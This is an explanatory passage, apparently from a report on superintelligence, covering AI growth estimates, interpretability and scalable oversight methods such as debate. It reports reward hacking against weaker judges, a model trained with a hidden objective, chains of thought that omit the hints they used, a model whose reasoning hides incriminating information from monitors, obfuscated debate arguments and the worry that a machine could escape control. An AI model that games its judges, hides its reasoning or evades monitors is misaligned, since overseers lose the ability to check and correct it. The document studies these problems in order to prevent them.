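The trends may not last, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a faster growth rate, more than thirtyfold a year once they include improvements that developers make after the main training. But they expect power supplies and other limits to keep the largest training runs from growing beyond about 10,000 times their 2025 size. With another thousandfold gain from algorithms, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 million in a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is a thousandth of Genewein and colleagues' total for the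 decade.

Predicting what all this computing power would achieve is even harder. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which fits a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers estimate progress in algorithms partly from benchmark scores. Ten more years of tenfold yearly growth would add about 150 points, compared with about 41 for the whole advance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra by Epoch AI's figures.

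The estimates are more informative about the price of existing abilities. Even without growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if the best models stopped improving, many people could eventually afford abilities that only the richest companies can afford now.

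### When improvement feeds on itself

The growth estimate assumes steady rates, but recursive self-improvement could change the rates themselves. A simple equation describes the possibilities:

dC/dt = k × C^p

C is the ability of AI systems, dC/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall pace, and p is how strongly greater ability speeds up further progress. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and C becomes infinite on a definite date.

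If C = 1 at the start, k = 1 and p = 1.5, the solution is C = 1/(1 − t/2)². The denominator is zero at t = 2. The table compares this case with smaller values of p.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in finite systems to bend into an S-shape, but nobody knows at what level this would happen. An early warning would be difficult because the three curves differ by less than 15% at time 0.5, while METR's measurements can be off by a factor of two. The date is also sensitive to p. If p were 1.1 instead of 1.5, C would become infinite at time 10.

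*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion for self-reinforcing improvement. Each system must help build a successor that needs less effort for the next advance of similar size, or that gets further on the same budget, and this must continue from one generation to the next. Faster progress alone is not enough, because a company could release better models more and more often simply by adding researchers and chips, even if each improvement took more work than the last.

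### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful recent attempt to answer this with data. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1.
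2. **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** They estimate this at 6.5, using the ECI as the measure of ability.
3. **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, the third number has to be at least 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% or so more productive. To see how close the industry is, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that the benefit was close to zero 16 points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product just under 0.6. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own, though it seems to be getting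 stronger.

This rough calculation could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have contributed most of the gain. If productivity had risen from two to four times its original level over the last four points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

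Two companies have reported signs of such an increase. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Both reports come from companies that sell these models, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the models are used, not how much they help.

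Acceleration could also start and then stop, because AI may improve some parts of the work much faster than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $1 million. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total falls from $2 million to about $1 million, and further progress on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Experiments could be the bottleneck. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. Progress might also be fast only where programs can check the results, as in coding and mathematics, and remain slow in the rest of the economy.

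The calculation leaves out the effect of money. Better models earn more, and companies can spend the income on chips and data, so total feedback could be stronger than 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower. They say AI companies could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. A trial that randomly assigned teams models of different ability would measure the missing number more directly.

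### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind could last and points out how much some theories of an intelligence explosion assume. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth to be physically possible is not enough.

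His best example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with the same kind of curve as p above 1 and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Decades of good data supported that extrapolation, but growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Intelligence also doesn't seem to keep pace with hardware. The number of transistors on a chip has increased 33 million times in 50 years, and Thorstad questions whether computers could be 33 million times more intelligent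 in any sense.

Thorstad is equally critical of an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who noted that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed. According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he replies that this is a single observation at one level of ability, so it can't show that the pattern would continue at much higher levels.

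Thorstad's case is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but weaker against a shorter burst. Falling research productivity doesn't rule out such a burst, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if better AI adds enough research effort. Unlike new drugs, which do not discover further drugs, AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A burst that ended well short of that would count as a failed prediction, but it could still produce systems whose work people can't check.

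## How could people understand a mind that knows more than they do?

To understand why a machine acts as it does, people would need to know not only what it can do but also what it represents (the concepts it uses), how it reasons with those concepts, and what it values (which outcomes it tends to choose). Researchers can make progress on one of these without the others. For example, they might find that a model has a concept of deception without learning whether it uses the concept to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

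### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Nobody has a general superintelligence to practise on, but chess programs have been better than any human for decades. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. People have written down what they know about the game for centuries, so ideas that a machine uses but people don't know should be easier to spot in chess than in medicine or physics. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to people.

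AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges a position, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the layers of the network produce thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction among these numbers. In other words, there is a set of weights such that multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results shows how strongly the concept is present. They searched for these weights in three steps:

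1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The ideas behind such moves were probably ones that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with several lines that it rejected.
3. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, or a lower score if the plan was to avoid something. They favoured solutions that used few activations, to leave out irrelevant information.

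Most of the candidate concepts were no use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on examples of a concept improved it much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested novelty by trying to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

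The human pupils were four grandmasters who all held or had held world titles. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
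| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour made Black weaken the defences around the king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that pawn move, White would have a losing position. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way.

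Four people and about a hundred puzzles are not much evidence, and Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other difficult positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. An answer was also "correct" only if it matched what AlphaZero would play, so the test measured how well people could predict the machine. They could get better at this without being able to explain its moves.

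The study also had unusually favourable conditions, with some of the best chess players in the world, a game with clear rules, and concepts the researchers had selected because they were easy to teach. The candidate concepts they rejected probably include a lot of noise, but some may be real concepts that are hard to teach, and those could matter most with a superintelligence.

### Looking inside a language model

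Language models are harder to study than chess programs because they can produce text on any subject, and usually there is no single best answer. Each activation also tends to contribute to many unrelated concepts, so interpretability researchers often train a second network to re-express the activations as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, for example "Texas".

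*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used features to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This kind of intervention shows that the model uses the feature, whereas a label shows only that the feature tends to be active when the concept is present.

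The same research showed why asking a model how it works is not enough. Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the answer and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned this explanation from human writing, which is not how it had learned to add.

The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a more discouraging result when it tested whether features could help detect harmful requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith and colleagues, 2025). A linear probe, a much simpler tool that uses a single direction in the raw activations, did better than the features, especially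 on requests unlike those in its training examples. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority.

Interpretability has worked better alongside other tools. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score its answers, such as by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. Because the successful teams could search the training data for clues, the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The hidden goal was also one that people had invented and could easily recognise.

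### A workspace of unspoken words

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, is meant to find what a model is ready to write but has not written. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how each output of a calculation responds to small changes in each input.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed table turns the list into a score for every token that could come next. The lens applies this to the middle of the network, in four steps:

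1. Calculate how a small change in the list at a middle layer would affect the final lists, both for the same token and for later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts.
3. Use the average to translate a new list from the middle layer into the form it would have at the end.
4. Apply the model's own table to get a score for every token, and read off the highest.

Apart from some rescaling, the score is U × J × h, where h is the list at the middle layer, J is the average effect from step 2 and U is the model's table. J is an average because in any one text a change might make a word more likely by accident. Averaging across many situations shows which words the list tends to produce.

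The words the lens shows are often in neither the input nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts". When the model read faulty code, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. In models trained to misbehave, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

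Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes work in the background and a few of their results become available to all of them. They report that the model can describe the contents of its workspace, change them when asked, and use them in many kinds of task. When they suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

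They also used the idea to change a model's behaviour, by training it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, which they had not directly trained it to do. Removing the new representations from the workspace undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the representations a model uses to talk about its principles also affect what it does.

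The comparison with the brain is limited because a brain sends signals round in loops, whereas the broadcasting that Gurnee and colleagues observed happens in a single pass through the network. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside comments, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who both helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the research changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an openly available model and concluded that the result does not establish whether the model has subjective experience.

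The basic lens can only produce single tokens from the model's vocabulary, which is the bigger limitation for understanding a superintelligence. It is also unreliable in roughly the first third of the network, and most of the model's representations lie outside the workspace. If a model used a concept that had no word, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing useful, and an auditor could easily conclude that nothing important was there.

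### Reasoning that people can read

Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to produce the next token, so on long problems it writes down partial results and uses them later. People and monitoring programs can also read these results. OpenAI has said that this helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo.

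A model's chain of thought may leave out things that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Reading the chain of thought can therefore reveal a problem, but finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that there is none.

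In 2025 Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called this way of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reported that the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based these conclusions largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. In the company's wider alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

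Astra may therefore behave better than Sol even though it is harder to monitor. This is only partly reassuring, because developers monitor a model in case they are wrong about how it behaves. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

New model designs could make reasoning even harder to read. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The model can therefore do more calculation between one token and the next, and needs to write less of it out as text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

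A standard might keep the reasoning readable, but companies would have to give up designs that perform better when it isn't. If the reasoning became unreadable, tools such as the Jacobian lens could replace only part of what was lost, because the lens produces a list of words, which does not show how an argument fits together. Even a complete and honest chain of thought might be too long or technical for people to judge without help from other AI systems.

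### Measuring what a model prefers

People can disagree with a goal even if they understand all the reasoning that serves it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out what models value using a method from economics. The researchers made each model choose between two outcomes at a time, rather than describe its values, and checked whether its choices were consistent.

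They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The model's chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. For example, suppose that A has an average value of 1.5 and B of 1, and that each has a variance of 0.5. The difference is 0.5 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose A about 69% of the time. If one set of values predicts most of the choices, the model's preferences are consistent in this sense.

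Larger models were more consistent. One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

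There are good reasons not to take that figure literally. Nobody gave GPT-4o power over anyone's life, and a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, found that small changes in the format of a survey could greatly change the values that models appeared to have. A model's answers to one set of questions also did little to predict its answers to others. The study was mainly about whether models share the values of particular cultures, but its criticism applies to any attempt to measure values with questionnaires.

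Both findings can be true, because a model can answer one kind of question consistently and still answer differently when the format changes. Consistency also does not show where the preferences come from. A model that imitates a character from its training data could answer as consistently as one with stable goals. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare a model's stated choices with its behaviour on real tasks, then change the relevant representations to see whether the choices and the behaviour change together. Even then, the results would cover only outcomes that people had thought of and could describe.

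### Concepts with no human counterpart

Alexander Lerchner proposed an abstraction barrier that would confine AI systems to human concepts. People might also face a barrier if a more capable system used concepts with no human equivalent.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares two sets of concepts, those a machine can understand and those a human can. Some of the machine's concepts are unfamiliar to people but become clear with effort or a good explanation. Others may be "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. Interpretability depends on the conjecture that few or none of these are vital to how a model behaves. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and it is hard to test because a concept that researchers cannot recognise looks much like noise.

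Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the conjecture to fail for a superintelligence. He argues that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some of its decisions. Adults may tell a small child that a stork brings babies, and the child understands only because the story leaves out the truth. Yampolskiy also predicts that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. This is a poor argument, because an IQ score does not measure how difficult an idea is.

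"Completely" and "fully accurate" are also demanding conditions. A doctor can explain why a drug works without describing every molecule, and the patient can still make a sensible decision. But the patient has to trust the doctor to leave out only what doesn't matter. A superintelligent machine would often choose what to leave out, so a simplified explanation would be safe only if people had some other reason to trust it.

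*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) connects the problem to Yudkowsky and Soares's case against building superintelligence. On the paper's reading, they claim that such a machine would understand people better than people understood it, and could therefore escape their control. The paper suggests that knowing we cannot understand a system may itself be useful, because a developer could treat that as a reason not to build or release it.

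The main reply is that language models need human concepts because they learn to predict human writing. Interpretability research gives this some support, since it keeps finding concepts that people recognise, though researchers can label only the concepts they recognise. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers are biased towards finding human-like properties in models, and that a model's concept of "safety" may not match the human one even if it looks similar.

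Chess provides better evidence, because AlphaZero learned without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in its activations. People and machines may therefore arrive at some of the same concepts because they face the same problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument more broadly, citing evidence that models trained on text and models trained on images represent the world more similarly as they improve. However, the similarity reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

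AI may also share fewer concepts with people as it develops. Genewein and colleagues judge that most of AI's achievements so far, including AlphaGo's famous 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, explored or combined ideas within a framework people had provided. They suggest that superintelligence may require creating new frameworks, as the founders of quantum theory did. If a system learned to do this from physical experiments rather than human writing, people would have much less reason to expect it to think in human concepts. The reply is therefore weaker for the systems that would most deserve to be called superintelligent than for those that resemble today's language models.

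People could also learn new concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for concepts that humans and machines do not yet share. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, until the word has the intended effect. In their first tests, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. These were easy concepts that people already had. For a difficult one, people would need to learn the word from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's plans. They might then be able to tell when a machine was using the concept, and what it usually did next, without knowing how to define the word.

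## How could people supervise work they cannot check themselves?

Even if people learned to recognise some of a machine's concepts, they would still have to judge whether its work was good. Developers need that judgement during training, because a supervisor who can't tell good work from bad rewards whatever looks good.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems while a weaker model scored its solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training. The model's scores kept rising, but after an early peak it solved fewer and fewer of the problems. It had learned to exploit the weaker model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Without the correct answers, the researchers would have seen only the rising scores.

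Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger system. One approach gives the supervisor an AI assistant that has an incentive to find mistakes. Another accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to stop the stronger model from copying them. A third uses an AI with no goals of its own to do the checking.

### Two AI systems and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave more true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

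*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second objects to one step, which relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company has a different version installed. A person can look up the version in a minute and settle the debate without understanding the rest of the program.

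Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. A judge working alone can check answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof, such as a completed grid showing that a sudoku can be solved. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

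Debate can help a judge assess a claim whose full proof is too long to read. Suppose a debater claims that the first player can force a win in a board game of 20 moves, with ten options at each move. A full proof has to answer everything the second player might do in ten turns, which makes 10 billion lines of play. In a debate, the two systems play the game once, and the judge reads only 20 moves. The first debater can force a win if the claim is true, and the second can prevent one if it is false.

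Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a simple image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents tried to convince it. However, the agents could only show it real pixels, whereas debaters who use words can make things up. The complexity argument also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any mistake.

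### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X of a suitable size and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

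Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several plausible but false claims to build on.

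If such an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks a step at random will miss the flaw 99 times out of 100. The judge can therefore hardly tell it from an honest argument, in which every step passes the check. The rules could require debaters to write out their whole case in steps that a person can follow, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written case can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

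Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence rests on experience and on concepts the layperson lacks. An honest machine that used unfamiliar concepts might likewise be unable to prove its claims, and so lose debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that an argument nobody can check counts against the side that made it. One system, the prover, defends a claim, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities:

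1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, in the same way, until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If code looks fragile, the estimator can give a low probability to the claim that it works, and the prover then has to supply convincing tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

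An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. In an argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. Hardly anyone can estimate probabilities that precisely, so the method rejects such arguments even when they are correct.

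This could rule out a lot of useful work. The honest arguments Barnes and Christiano drew up for their physics questions were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. The new rules therefore do more to protect the judge from obfuscation than to help an honest system get a complicated truth accepted. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its present authors found and corrected the mistake.

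### How well do people judge debates?

The proofs assume that the judge answers the small questions at the end correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well debate works with real judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and arranged the study so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims.

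The debates raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate helped, but guessing would give 50%, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but chance could easily explain this. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote.

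In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge when the evidence stays the same. They asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to exploit people's tendency to stick with the first thing they hear. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever suspect it accused.

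The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect of average rhetoric may be smaller. But training would select rhetoric in much the same way, by rewarding whatever phrasing persuaded the judge. People in the study faced debaters that had not trained against them, so the result may understate how persuasive a trained debater could become.

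### Weaker models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in a large training run, so the judge will often be another model. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped such judges less reliably. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed, adding the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference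 in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its criticism. For example, a judge can trace what a program does with an input that supposedly makes it fail. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. Checking the criticism may be harder for superhuman work, because a judge can check a counterexample to a program much more easily than an objection to a research strategy.

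Kenton and colleagues used debate in training by adding a critic to the mathematics experiment, with one model learning to be both solver and critic. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and the model kept most of its gains. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of the problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained with scores from an answer key. Keeping the gains matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

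Without restrictions, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but such a limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This experiment is the best evidence so far that debate can work in training, but it also shows that the rules need careful adjustment. Here, developers adjusted them using an answer key, which they would not have for superhuman work.

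### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

OpenAI's former Superalignment team tried a different approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Instead of improving the supervisor's judgement, it tested how much a strong model could get out of poor supervision. The experiment used three models:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This was the weak supervisor.
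2. The small model answered new questions, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model on its answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This was the strong ceiling.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

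Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the large model trained on the supervisor's answers gets 72%. The large model has gained 12 of the 20 points available, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean that the large model was no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 would mean that it reached the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues used a version of this measure to report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, though their baseline was the result without a critic rather than the judge's own ability.

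A large student model can outperform its weaker teacher in this way because it has already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text. The teacher's answers mainly need to indicate which task to do. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues mathematically that the method cannot work without that earlier training, although the proof uses a much simplified version of the training.

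The type of mistake also matters. If a supervisor's mistakes are random, a model can copy them only by memorising each one, so it will often learn the correct rule instead. But if the supervisor always prefers longer answers, the model can easily learn that preference. People's mistakes often follow patterns like this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned weak model could also pass its misalignment on to the strong model it supervises, but does not test this.

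Later work suggests ways to reduce the copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the strong model can do. It concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that developers should stop training before the strong model starts to fit the supervisor's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that developers can avoid replacing good answers with worse ones. A classifier trained on one science test also worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels.

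For superintelligence, the size of the gap between supervisor and student is a greater concern. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two were of similar size. A supervisor with 7 billion parameters helped a model of the same size more than a supervisor with 1.5 billion. Larger students also improved more, but in the example the paper gives, their supervisors were larger too. The gap between people and a superintelligent machine would be large, which is the less favourable case.

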